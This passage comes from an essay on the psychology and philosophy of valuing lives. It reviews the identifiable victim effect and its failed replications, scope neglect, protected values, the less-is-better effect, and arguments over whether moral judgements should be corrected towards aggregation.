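In Kogut and Ritov's second study, 112 students rated their feelings on a seven-point scale. Those who saw one identified child reported more distress (5.3) than those who read about one unidentified child (4.0) or about eight children, with or without details (4.4). Ratings of sympathy and compassion hardly varied between conditions. More distressed students tended to offer more money, although the correlation was only 0.30, and the difference in offers between conditions became weaker when the researchers controlled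 for distress. These results are roughly what attribute substitution predicts if donors decide how much to give by how distressed they feel.

Valuation by prototype does not predict all of these results. If people judge a group by its typical member, eight photographed children should attract about as much in donations as one, but they attracted roughly half. Kogut and Ritov suggest that people process information about an individual differently because they see one person as a coherent unit and can more easily take her point of view. On that account, a group brings a prototype to mind less strongly. This is an extra assumption, and it would be worth making only if the drop from one child to eight were reliable.

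### Teaching donors about the effect

If the effect is a mistake, explaining it to people ought to help. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested this in *Sympathy and callousness* with 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. Each had just earned $5 for a survey and could give some of it to Save the Children. Some first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Then half of the participants read about Rokia, the girl from Mali who also appeared in the Swedish appeals, and half read statistics about millions of hungry people in four African countries.

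| | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| With the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people consistent by making them less generous to Rokia. The average gift across both appeals fell from $2.00 to $1.31. If a dollar does the same good through either appeal, the lesson reduced the good these donors did by about a third.

Some donors may have taken the lesson as a hint that they should give Rokia less. Small and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which they told people either that donors react more to specific victims or that they react less to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference. In a third study, they printed the statistics beside Rokia's story, and gifts fell from $2.38 to $1.43. In a fourth, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings, but the two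 groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave in response to the statistics. Small and colleagues conclude that thinking deliberately can suppress people's sympathy but does not easily create it.

Small and colleagues say the bias is only that people care inconsistently. Since there is no correct amount to give, the effect can't be called a bias towards giving too much to Rokia or too little to the many. Donors could become consistent by giving less to Rokia or more to the others, and the experiment doesn't show that $1.36 is closer to what they value than $2.83. A donor might reason that every child deserves the concern she felt for Rokia, or that Rokia has no better claim than millions of others whom she was not going to help. Small and colleagues add that appeals built around one victim may do more good on balance even if they misdirect some money, because people might give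 much less without them.

The donors may also have been consistent. Those who read the appeal for Rokia were told that her life would "be changed for the better" as a result of their gift. The statistical appeal described enormous problems and gave no such assurance, so donors who wanted to be sure of achieving something had a reason to prefer Rokia. Small and colleagues acknowledge that a feeling that gifts would make little difference to such large problems may have contributed, but they point out that this does not easily explain why a lesson about psychology should lower gifts to Rokia.

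### Larger experiments

All of these experiments were fairly small, and their results have not held up well in later work. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly 20 cents when people have $5 to give and their gifts vary as much as those in the Rokia experiment. The correlation was 0.10 when the identified victim was a single person, and slightly negative when there were several.

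Even this estimate may be too high. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, their estimate fell to 0.002. They then repeated two of the Rokia experiments with a preregistered plan, which fixed the method and analysis in advance. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replication attempts, lists theirs as failed, with an effect of zero to three decimal places. Because giving did not differ between Rokia and the statistics, the lesson had no difference to reduce, and Maier and colleagues found no sign that it had any effect.

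*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans in place of 112 students. The combination of one victim and identifying details accounted for about 6% of the variation in offers in the original study and none in the replication. People offered about as much for an unidentified child as for an identified one, and about as much for one child as for eight. They offered less when the children had Russian names and the description gave their nationality, so the survey could detect some differences.

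The main weakness of both replications is that the donations were hypothetical, so respondents gave up no money. Majumder and colleagues' respondents offered an average of about $3 of a possible $5, and many chose the maximum, which left little room for a photograph to raise the figure. The Rokia experiments used real money, and Lee and Feeley found a statistically reliable effect only in studies with real donations. But the difference between real and hypothetical donations was not itself significant, so while a large experiment with real money is worth running, these results don't give us reason to expect that it would find the effect.

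Hypothetical answers are poor evidence of how much people will give. Kogut and Ritov's students hypothetically offered 84 shekels to the photographed child, but in a later study, where students had been paid 10 shekels and could give real money, the average was 6.4. The amounts are not directly comparable, because the 10 shekels probably suggested a suitable size of gift. Hypothetical answers can still show whether a change of wording alters what people say, if enough people see each version and the scale leaves room for their answers to differ. Here the direction of the effect was the same with real money, as the later study's 78 students gave an average of 6.4 shekels for one child and 3.2 for eight. That study had no unidentified victims, so it could not test whether identification mattered.

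The literature on group size conflicts with the replications. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, concludes that people tend to help less as the number of victims grows. However, any bias in which studies were published would also bias their average, and the large experiment with children from Darfur found no such decline in donations.

If the replications are right, favouritism towards one named child is not well established, either as a human value or as a human error. But the replications don't show that people's valuations meet the aggregative benchmark either. Majumder and colleagues' respondents offered about the same amount to save one child as to save eight at the same total cost, and Maier and colleagues suggest that the older findings are better understood as insensitivity to the number of victims. The simplest form of valuation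 by prototype predicts this insensitivity without assuming that a single face has any special influence.

### Judgements settled by a rule

The feature that decides a judgement can also be that an act breaks a rule. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people say they will not trade for anything, such as a refusal to let a species die out for profit. Many people who held such a value also said the amount of harm didn't matter, so destroying one species by a single act was as bad as destroying a hundred.

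If this is read as a claim about outcomes, it is an extreme form of scope neglect. It is easier to ask whether an act breaks the rule than to compare losses with gains, and the first question has the same answer for one species as for a hundred. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar case in *Moral Heuristics* (2005), arguing that people apply rules that work well in ordinary cases to cases where the reasons for the rules are absent.

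Respondents who say "the amount doesn't matter" may mean only that no amount makes the act permissible. They can consider two acts absolutely forbidden and still think one has far worse results, just as a judge can find two people equally guilty of theft when one stole more. Their answers about how wrong an act is therefore cannot show how much they value what the act destroys.

Protected values are also less rigid than people claim. Baron and Leshner (2000) found that many respondents who had ruled out any trade-off would accept one when the harm was small or unlikely enough, or after they had thought of a counterexample. Bartels and Medin (2007) found that people with protected values responded less to the numbers than other people did when the questions drew attention to the act, but more when the questions drew attention to the consequences. One would expect this of people who care strongly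 about forests or fish, and so want as many as possible to survive, but who also object to destroying any of them.

Many protected values forbid doing harm without forbidding people to let it happen. This leads to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from failing to act. Ritov and Baron (1990) described a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. On the benchmark, a parent should vaccinate as long as the vaccine kills fewer than 10 in every 10,000. Many respondents refused unless it killed far fewer, and some would not accept any deaths from the vaccine.

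In a later study, Ritov and Baron (1999) asked people to imagine a convoy of food trucks on its way to a refugee camp. Sending it to a larger camp instead would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. People who thought it was always wrong to cause such deaths were more reluctant to redirect the trucks. On the benchmark, not redirecting them means a net loss of 900 lives. The reluctance is less clearly an error about values, because the people in the first camp might have a claim to food already on its way to them, and respondents might hold whoever redirected it responsible for the deaths there.

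People sometimes choose the more harmful option even though they have considered the consequences. Certain Catholic hospitals that oppose abortion would remove a pregnant woman's womb to save her life, but would not perform an abortion to save it. Either operation ends the pregnancy and kills the fetus, but removing the womb also leaves the woman unable to have children, so the abortion does less harm. The hospitals know this, and they rely on a doctrine that distinguishes intending a death from merely foreseeing it. That doctrine may be wrong, but a person who has studied both outcomes and still applies it is not hastily substituting one feature for the whole. Someone who reacted to the word "abortion" and thought no further could reach the same verdict, and a survey that records only verdicts would count the two people together.

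### Rules that work by leaving things out

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer denies that ignoring information necessarily makes a judgement worse. In 1991 he called Kahneman and Tversky's research programme a "conceptual dead end", and he has since argued that simple rules often do better than elaborate calculation when the future is uncertain. In his view, whether a rule is rational depends on how well it suits the environment in which people use it.

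One of his favourite examples comes from investing, where the simplest way to divide savings among several funds is to put an equal share in each. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of financial data and found that none did consistently better. Unlike equal division, these methods have to estimate how each fund will perform and how the funds will move together, and with limited data the errors in those estimates outweigh the gains from the calculation.

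The same reasoning gives a reasonable defence of many moral rules. An official who considers sacrificing some people to benefit more has to estimate how many will benefit, whether the plan will work and what precedent it will set. She may also stand to gain from concluding that her plan helps more people than it harms. If her estimates are bad enough, following a flat prohibition throughout her career will produce better results than calculating afresh each time. Other salient features might be useful for the same reason. A helper can usually reach a person in plain sight, and the worst moment of a painful experience is a useful guide to how dangerous it would be to repeat it.

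Gigerenzer accepts that simple rules are sometimes bad ones. In his work on moral behaviour he describes a battalion of German reserve policemen in 1942 whose commander told them before a massacre of Jewish civilians that they did not have to take part. Only about a dozen of some 500 opted out at first. Gigerenzer suggests that many of the rest were following the rule "don't break ranks", which serves soldiers and colleagues well in most situations. A rule that people apply without considering the consequences will sometimes cause terrible harm.

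His defence is also hard to apply to the experiments. Simple rules do well because people's estimates are unreliable, but in the convoy problem the researchers supply the numbers and ask respondents to take them as certain. A defender can reply that people rightly distrust such certainty because they have seldom met it in life, so they answer as if the numbers might be wrong. This plausibly explains some refusals, and researchers could check it by asking respondents how many deaths they really expected.

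More importantly, the investment rule succeeds by a standard everyone accepts, which is higher returns for less risk. To show that a moral rule succeeds, someone must first say what counts as success. If success means saving more lives, the rule is a tool for aggregation under uncertainty, and a person who values it for that reason should be willing to set it aside once she is sure of the numbers. A person who accepts that 900 more people will die and still would not redirect the trucks either is applying the rule to a case it does not suit or does not regard it as a tool.

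## Tests that separate a mistake from a preference

Someone who refuses to redirect a food convoy, knowing that 900 more people will die, may not be mistaken about her own values. The same could be true of someone who offers about $80 to save birds, however many there are. Some critics of the research on scope neglect go further and deny that such an answer can be mistaken at all. The value of saving 20,000 birds depends on what the respondent cares about, and nobody can look up the correct figure. Each person in the bird survey answered only one question, and if that question has no right answer, it is hard to see how her answer could be wrong.

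The critics could say the same of a single person who gave much the same sum for all three numbers. The standard axioms of rational choice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, require her preferences between gambles to be consistent, but they don't restrict how she values birds. She may want at least 80 birds to survive and be indifferent to any beyond that. On this view, people who call her answer a bias are judging it by an assumption she doesn't share, that value is proportional to the number of birds.

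This is a good argument against calling a response an error merely because it is flat, but answers about value can still be mistaken. No figure is the correct price for a week's holiday, but someone who would pay $900 for the week and only $700 for the same week plus an extra day she would enjoy has made a mistake, because the two figures are inconsistent. Before looking for mistakes of this kind in the bird survey, we need to know what else could make a sensible person's answers flat.

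### Innocent explanations

Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, collect 13 explanations that environmental economists have offered for responses that don't vary with scope. Some involve flaws in the survey, and others would make the respondent's answer reasonable.

She may have little money to spare. Kahneman and colleagues thought the sums were too small for income to matter, but most of a household's spending is committed in the short run, so the amount it could redirect to birds this month may be a small fraction of its income. Even so, a small budget doesn't explain why people would spend nearly all of it on the smallest programme.

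Her concern may also level off. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study of giant panda conservation in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of land and almost nothing for another hectare once there were already 200. That makes sense for someone who wants pandas to have enough room.

Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The scope trials*, showed that ordinary consumer theory allows the response to scope to be as small as one likes. Let U(x, q) be a person's satisfaction from x dollars of other spending and q units of wildlife. If her income is y, the most she would pay to raise wildlife from q₀ to q₁ is the sum W that leaves her exactly as well off as before:

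U(y − W, q₁) = U(y, q₀)

A larger q₁ makes the left side bigger, so W has to rise to restore the balance. How far W can rise depends on whether wildlife can replace other goods. Some people might give up nearly everything they buy in return for enough wildlife, and their payments always respond to scope. For others, substitution is limited, and more wildlife raises their satisfaction only up to a ceiling. Amiran and Hagen call a utility function with this property directionally bounded. W then approaches a ceiling too, and near it even an enormous increase in q₁ may add only a few cents.

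One simple curve with a ceiling fits the bird payments rather well:

W(n) = $88.10 × n / (n + 202)

It gives $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, but it also gives $44 for 202, so a person with these values would be halfway to complete satisfaction after 202 rescues. Someone could have such values, and researchers could check whether respondents do by asking about a programme that saves 200 birds. Amiran and Hagen conclude in *The scope trials* that failing a scope test is not in itself a reason to reject a survey. They are right, but they have shown only that flat answers can come from consistent preferences, not that the respondents have such preferences.

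In theory, the amount people will pay to prevent a small increase in their own risk of death should be roughly proportional to the size of the increase. Leiter and Pruckner, in *Proportionality of Willingness to Pay to Small Risk Changes*, asked 1,005 people in Austria what they would pay to prevent an increase of 1 in 42,500 or 3 in 42,500. Both increases are too small for the value of avoiding further risk to diminish much, so people should pay roughly three times as much to prevent the larger one. They offered significantly more, but a significant difference is a much weaker result than a threefold one.

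A respondent might instead be paying for moral satisfaction, the feeling of having done something good. If $80 buys that feeling, she has no reason to pay more for a larger programme. Some evidence suggests that payments reflect more than concern for the result. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), people offered somewhat more to deal with a harm when humans had caused it than when nature had.

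Still, moral satisfaction is a poor general explanation. According to *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994), a psychological model of altruism could explain what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. Taxes should then weaken the effect, but the Midwestern households in the water survey were voting on taxes and still offered nothing for the additional area. Bishop (2018) adds that similar anomalies occur when people value private goods, including in real transactions, where moral satisfaction is an implausible motive. In *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments and found the results generally inconsistent with explanations based on moral satisfaction, limited budgets, or people seeing the payment as a contribution to a cause.

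Finally, she may not believe the survey. A promise to save 200,000 birds sounds harder to keep than a promise to save 2,000, so she may doubt it more and expect about the same result from both. Lopes and Kipperberg found signs of this in a survey about preventing oil spills in Arctic Norway. Norwegians would pay an average of 1,086 kroner to avoid a small spill and 1,869 to avoid a very large one, the only statistically significant difference among the four spill sizes. The effect of size became clearer when the researchers accounted for how likely each respondent thought the measures were to work.

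### Paying more for less

The least demanding test is dominance. If one option contains everything in another, plus something else worth having, nobody should value it less. The test doesn't depend on how fast value rises, so a person whose concern levels off, or stops growing completely after 80 birds, will still pass it. Researchers ask people to value a larger and a smaller good, and a lower value for the larger one signals an error.

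*Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) found that people's valuations of ordinary goods can fail such tests. Hsee asked 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor served 8 ounces in an underfilled 10-ounce cup, and the other served 7 ounces in an overfilled 5-ounce cup. He also asked 104 students about a dinner service in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces, and the larger had the same 24 plus six intact cups, one intact saucer and nine broken pieces. Some students valued only one of the two options (separate evaluation), while others saw both side by side (joint evaluation).

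| Average price offered | Larger option | Smaller option |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, separate evaluation | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| Ice cream, joint evaluation | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Dinner service, separate evaluation | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Dinner service, joint evaluation | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Hsee's explanation is that people judging an option alone rely on the features they can easily evaluate, even if other features matter more to them. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see that a cup is half empty or overflowing. He found the same with gifts. Students thought a friend who gave a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, was more generous than one who gave a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500.

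The less-is-better effect has replicated better than the identifiable victim effect. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the scarf, ice cream and dinner service studies with 403 people, following a preregistered plan. In separate evaluation, people favoured the lesser option in all three. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation for the ice cream, less than half the original effect, and about three-quarters of a standard deviation for the dinner service.

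Hsee says that these results do not strictly violate dominance, because students in separate evaluation saw only one option and so nobody knowingly preferred less. But he assigned similar students to each version, so we can infer that those who saw the larger set would, on average, have offered more if they had seen the smaller one. Neither moral satisfaction nor a limited budget can explain this.

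The test can mislead when the extra items have a hidden drawback. A buyer has to throw the broken saucers away, and might reasonably wonder what else had happened to a set with seven of its eight saucers broken. More generally, any pattern of choices becomes consistent if we describe the options finely enough. A person who loves eating from a full cup makes no mistake in paying more for 7 ounces. To call the result an error, we have to judge which differences people could sensibly care about. That judgement is easy for the ice cream, because most buyers would agree that they wanted more of it. It is much harder for a rescue, because people disagree about whether the proportion of a group that survives matters.

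The bird survey passes the test in any case, since the only fall in payments was the $2 dip in the middle.

### Offering a second purchase

By the survey averages, the first 2,000 birds are worth $80, or $0.04 each. The next 198,000 add $8, or about $0.00004 each. Each bird in the first group is therefore worth about a thousand times as much as each bird in the second, although they differ only in their place in the count.

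Suppose Dina would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. In the add-up test, researchers ask how much she would pay for a second programme to save the other 198,000. They could ask after she has paid $80 for the first programme, or tell her that someone else has paid for it and the first 2,000 birds are already safe. Her answer should depend on why her original two amounts were so close.

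| Reason for the flat answers | Second offer after she has paid $80 | Second offer if the first 2,000 are safe at no cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Her concern levels off | About $8 | About $8 |
| She can spare only $88 | $8 or less | Up to $88 |
| She is buying moral satisfaction | Anything up to about $88 | About $88 |
| She doubts that large programmes work | About $87 | About $87 |
| She is pricing a picture of one bird | About $88 | About $88 |

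The figure for doubt assumes that Dina values every bird at $0.04 but expects a very large programme to save only 1.1% of the birds it promises. That would explain her $88 for 200,000 birds, and a promise to save 198,000 would then be worth about $87 to her.

If Dina offers $8 both times, her concern may still level off, and we have no grounds for saying she misreported her values. If she offers $8 after paying for the first programme and $88 when it is free, she may be short of money, or she may feel that she has already done her part.

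If she offered about $88 both times, her answers would fail the test and rule out the first two explanations. She still may not have made a mistake, because a person buying moral satisfaction gets it twice by giving twice. If she doubts the programmes, a credible guarantee should raise her offer as far as her budget allows. Researchers could remove the satisfaction of giving from her answers by asking how good each rescue would be if she had no part in it. If her answers still didn't add up, at least one of them would almost certainly misrepresent how much she values the birds.

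Adding-up tests are rare, and people dispute their results. In 2015 Desvousges, Mathews and Train reported that the amount people would pay for a set of water improvements did not match the sum of the amounts for its parts. Whitehead found in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates in "An adding up test"* that this result depended on how the averages were calculated. The share of people agreeing to pay did not always fall as the price rose, and in two of three further estimates the whole did not differ significantly from the sum of the parts. In *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, he also argued that the team had not carried out the test as economic theory requires.

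The original team replied with a list of 12 mistakes in his comment. Whitehead concedes one, his use of confidence intervals to compare the two estimates. Such intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, so comparing them can miss a real failure. The dispute makes the water survey weak evidence either way. It also illustrates a practical problem with the test. Every part needs its own estimate, and errors in any of them affect the sum.

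### Questions that have true answers

Another way to meet the no-right-answer objection is to test whether people also neglect quantity when a question does have a right answer. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes such an experiment by the psychologist Barbara Mellers. In early 2012, Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was facing an armed revolt. One group estimated the chance that the regime would fall within three months, and another estimated the chance that it would fall within six.

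On average, ordinary forecasters put the chance of Assad falling at 40% within three months and 41% within six. Any fall within three months is also a fall within six, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first, and it is. But the two figures imply that if Assad survived the first three months, he had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three (1 ÷ 60). If the danger had stayed constant, a 40% chance over three months would have meant 64% over six. This resembles the calculation about the birds, except that it concerns a fact. It is hard to think of a reason to expect the danger to drop so sharply after three months.

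Mellers also put the question to superforecasters, the most accurate participants in large forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes how the organisers picked out the top performers each year and put them in teams, where they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions. The superforecasters gave Assad a 15% chance of falling within three months and a 24% chance within six. If the risk were constant, 15% over three months would imply 28% over six, so their answers fit together far better. Each superforecaster was asked about only one period, so they seem to have thought about other periods without being prompted.

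In a 2015 discussion for the website Edge, Tetlock compares the forecasters' difficulty with the way people value ducks and the lakes of Ontario. He suggests attribute substitution as a cause of both. When people are asked how likely something is, they instead judge how good a story it makes. In another example, some people estimate the chance of a flood that kills at least 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and others estimate the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake breaking a dam. The second event makes a better story, even though it can't be more likely than the first.

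Forecasters want to be right, so these experiments show that people can neglect a quantity that matters by their own standards. That makes it more plausible that the bird respondents did the same. However, the Syrian result is unusually extreme. On other questions in the same research, ordinary forecasters responded to the length of the period, but too little.

A more serious limit of the comparison is that probability theory determines how the chances for the two halves of a period must combine, but no similar rule determines how much each additional bird should add to Dina's valuation. Forecasts can show that her answer may come from an unreliable way of thinking, but not what she would have said if she had thought about the number.

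### Why trust a comparison?

In surveys, people generally respond more strongly to quantity when they see both sizes than when they see only one. A reversal between joint and separate evaluation shows that the way of asking affects the answer. On its own, it can't show which way of asking distorts people's values, though many people take the side-by-side answers to be the true ones.

The argument for comparing options is that it supplies missing knowledge. In an earlier experiment, Hsee asked people about two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People valued the first more when they saw the dictionaries separately, and the second more when they saw them together. Someone who sees only one dictionary doesn't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Seeing the other lets her take account of the number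 of entries, which she presumably always thought important in a dictionary.

The forecasts support this view, because superforecasters thought about other periods and gave more coherent answers. Hsee also expects that people in the ice cream business would value 8 ounces above 7 even in separate evaluation, because they know what an ounce is worth. If these experts' separate answers did match the novices' joint ranking, that would be good evidence that comparison had informed the novices.

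But comparison also has effects of its own. The same circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. In the ice cream study, students who saw both servings offered 19% more for 14% more ice cream, a scope elasticity of about 1.3. It is hard to see why the eighth ounce would be worth more than each of the first seven. The averages are noisy, so this could be chance, but we would expect the same result if seeing the servings together had exaggerated a small difference. Respondents who see two programmes that differ only in a number also get a strong hint that the number ought to matter.

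One check would be to show one group of people a programme that saves 20,000 birds beside one that saves 2,000, and show another group the same programme beside one that saves 200,000. If the value people place on the 20,000-bird programme rises in the first pairing and falls in the second, the comparison is partly creating that value rather than just revealing it.

Comparing options can also lead people to neglect things they have good reason to care about. In a 1994 experiment by Max Bazerman and colleagues, business students considered job offers. Some offers paid well but paid similar colleagues more, while others paid less but paid them equally. Students found the higher-paying offers more acceptable when they compared offers, but the equal-pay offers more acceptable when they saw each one alone. Hsee regards fairness as a legitimate concern because unequal pay could affect a person's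 standing in the company and her relationship with her colleague. A student who chose the higher salary might spend years in a job she resented.

Hsee therefore thinks the more valid method depends on what we want to learn. Joint evaluation is better at identifying the objectively superior option, while separate evaluation may better predict how much people will enjoy what they get. He imagines a novelist who asks a critic to choose between two versions of her book. The critic reads both, but the public will read only one, so the version the critic chooses might not be the one readers would enjoy more.

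This defence of separate evaluation works much better for novels than for rescues. Readers' enjoyment is most of what a novelist wants to predict, whereas people cover oil ponds to save birds. A donor may feel as pleased with saving 2,000 birds as with saving 200,000, but the larger rescue still saves 198,000 more. Her separate answer may be accurate if the survey is measuring her satisfaction, but if it is measuring how much she thinks the rescue matters, there is more reason to prefer an answer she gives when she can judge the rescue's size.

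Even a side-by-side comparison shows the direction of Dina's preference more reliably than its strength. If she sees both programmes and says the larger is better, we can be fairly confident that she cares about the number. But if she says it is fifty times better, seeing the two numbers together may have strongly influenced that figure.

Comparing options side by side does not always make people respond to quantity. In joint evaluation, Vonasch and colleagues found only a small preference for the larger serving of ice cream. For the dinner service, the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation and not clearly distinguishable from zero. Perhaps some people didn't want the cups or disliked the broken pieces. If so, seeing everything at once may have made their reasons clearer without making them want the larger set.

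### Agreement after an explanation

Researchers could also show people their answers and ask whether they stand by them. They would tell Dina that she valued each later bird at a thousandth of each earlier one, and ask whether she meant to. If she says that she hadn't really thought about the number and wants to change her answer, this is evidence that the original misrepresented her values. On some theories, her values are whatever she would endorse after reflection. If she replies that a few thousand birds are enough for her, the case that she made a mistake is much weaker.

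People who call the bird result a bias often predict that respondents would reject their answers if they saw them together. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Explaining the bias to respondents can also easily lead them to agree, because someone told by a researcher that her answer is a well-known bias knows which reply the researcher expects. The explanation may also change what she cares about, as when the lesson on identifiable victims reduced gifts to Rokia without increasing gifts to anyone else.

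A fairer test would give Dina the arguments on both sides, including the possibility that her concern reasonably levels off, and spell out the consequences of each revision. If she decides that every bird matters equally, she has to accept either that 200,000 birds are worth $8,000 or that 2,000 are worth less than a dollar. She may then decide that neither follows from anything she believes, and that her $80 was only a fair contribution. The researchers should come back a month later and ask about sea turtles, without mentioning the birds. A person who has discovered something about her values should apply it to the turtles, while one who was being polite probably won't.

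How much weight Dina's second thoughts deserve also depends on who will act on them. She can revise her own donation on a hunch that she ignored the number, but an adviser needs better grounds to correct her answer for her.

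## Arguments for correcting judgements towards aggregation

An adviser who corrects Dina's answer for her needs a reason to trust aggregation more than Dina's own judgement. Philosophers have offered four arguments that might provide one. Two cast doubt on how people reach non-aggregative judgements. The other two are attempts to derive aggregative conclusions from beliefs most people already hold.

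### Numbers nobody can picture

In one outcome, a single person suffers two years of excruciating torture. In another, a vast number of people each have a hangnail that hurts mildly for one minute. Many people judge the torture worse however many hangnails there are. Broome (2004), in *Weighing Lives*, thinks we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers, because even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people. He compares them to bridge builders, who could judge a log by eye but needed engineering theory once they began spanning wide rivers with steel. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, rejects this argument but sets it out clearly:

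1. We cannot imagine very large numbers in the way the comparison requires.
2. Our intuitions about the comparison are reliable only if we can imagine them in that way.
3. So our intuitions about the comparison are unreliable.

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) adds that people are bad at compounding small quantities. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if folded in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Huemer thinks people make the same mistake when they say that no amount of headache relief could be worth a life. He uses the argument to defend the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Our feelings about the two populations depend mostly on how well each person's life goes and hardly at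 all on how many people there are, so we would prefer the smaller population whether or not numbers matter morally.

Pummer grants that we can't picture billions of hangnails, but argues that we can work out what we would think if we could. Two years of torture seems worse than four years of hangnail pain, and still seems worse as we repeatedly double the hangnail pain up to 128 years. We can imagine all these amounts, and many people are equally confident in their judgement at each one. Pummer argues that if some enormous number of hangnails would eventually strike us as worse than the torture, our confidence should already be slipping.

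That last step is doubtful. Pummer mentions that 10,000 hangnail pains might seem worse than one second of torture. At that rate, two years of torture would be as bad as 1.2 million years of hangnail pain, so at 128 years the torture would still be more than 9,000 times worse. Someone who simply added up the pain would be just as confident at 128 years as at four, so Pummer's test doesn't distinguish her from someone who thinks no number is enough.

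Pummer's better point is that many people who accept the rate for one second of torture reject it when the torture lasts minutes or hours. At that rate, an hour of torture would correspond to 36 million hangnail pains, or about 68 years' worth, which is well within the range Pummer thinks we can imagine. So an inability to picture billions can't be the whole reason people reject the rate.

In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) also considers the evidence from surveys like the one about birds and concludes that it does not justify dismissing intuitions about large numbers. One reason to agree is that the bird respondents may never have thought about the number, whereas someone comparing torture with hangnails knows that the comparison is about the number, even if she may still picture it badly.

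Even if the argument succeeds, it only removes a piece of evidence against aggregation. A person can stop trusting her intuition that no number of hangnails could outweigh torture without learning that some number could. Broome says we must rely on theory for such cases, but aggregation is only one of the available theories.

### Where a judgement comes from

A debunking argument tries to show that a judgement lacks support because its cause does not track what matters. The best-known example concerns a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to flip a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most also think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five.

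The philosopher Peter Singer suggests an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors lived in small groups where people could harm one another only at close range, so we inherited a strong aversion to shoving someone to his death but no comparable aversion to flipping switches. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, scanned people's brains as they considered such cases and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was up close and personal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

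1. People refuse to push the man because of an emotional reaction that evolution shaped.
2. The reaction responds to features, such as physical contact, that do not matter morally.
3. A judgement with such a cause is no evidence about what is right.
4. The judgement that five deaths are worse than one does not have such a cause.
5. So we should give up the first judgement and keep the second.

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) argues that arguments of this kind face a dilemma. If they rely only on the judgement's emotional or evolved origin, they depend on what Berker calls a "shoddy inference". Anger at cruelty is an emotion, but it may well be a response to something that matters. Evolution also gave us our eyesight, which we generally trust. If they rely instead on the claim that physical contact is morally irrelevant, that claim is itself a moral intuition,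 and the conclusion follows from it without any evidence from brain scans.

Greene (2014) argues in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* that the science still matters. There is a good case that it does, even if every such argument needs a moral premise, because people don't always know what they are reacting to. In other experiments by Greene and colleagues, roughly twice as many people approved of dropping the man through a trapdoor with a remote switch as approved of pushing him. Someone who had always explained her refusal by saying that it is wrong to use a person as a means would learn that physical contact may also be affecting her judgement, since the trapdoor uses him just as much. She could then decide whether contact should count. But many people also object to the trapdoor, and the experiment doesn't debunk their objection.

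Greene also defends a more general rule, that automatic reactions work well on problems that our genes, cultures or personal experience have had a chance to learn from, while unfamiliar problems call for deliberate reasoning. This is a good reason not to trust a gut feeling about a billion strangers, but a weaker reason to discount the aversion to killing someone with one's own hands, because such killing is among the oldest moral problems.

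The philosopher Guy Kahane objects that evolutionary debunking applies to more beliefs than Singer and Greene intend. Evolution can explain why we think pain is bad at least as easily as it can explain why we hesitate to push someone off a bridge, since animals that didn't mind injury would not have survived long. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that pushing is wrong, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, on which Singer and Greene's case for aggregation depends.

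Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek reply that evolution cannot explain the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Caring as much about strangers as about one's own children would have been a disadvantage, so they think we must have reached this principle by reasoning. But the principle doesn't tell us what is good for anyone, so the utilitarian still needs the belief that pain is bad. She can say that we know this from feeling pain, whatever role evolution played. This is plausible for one's own pain, but it does not establish how different people's pains combine. Even the principle of equal concern does not require adding them up, since Ana's square-root curve also treats every stranger alike.

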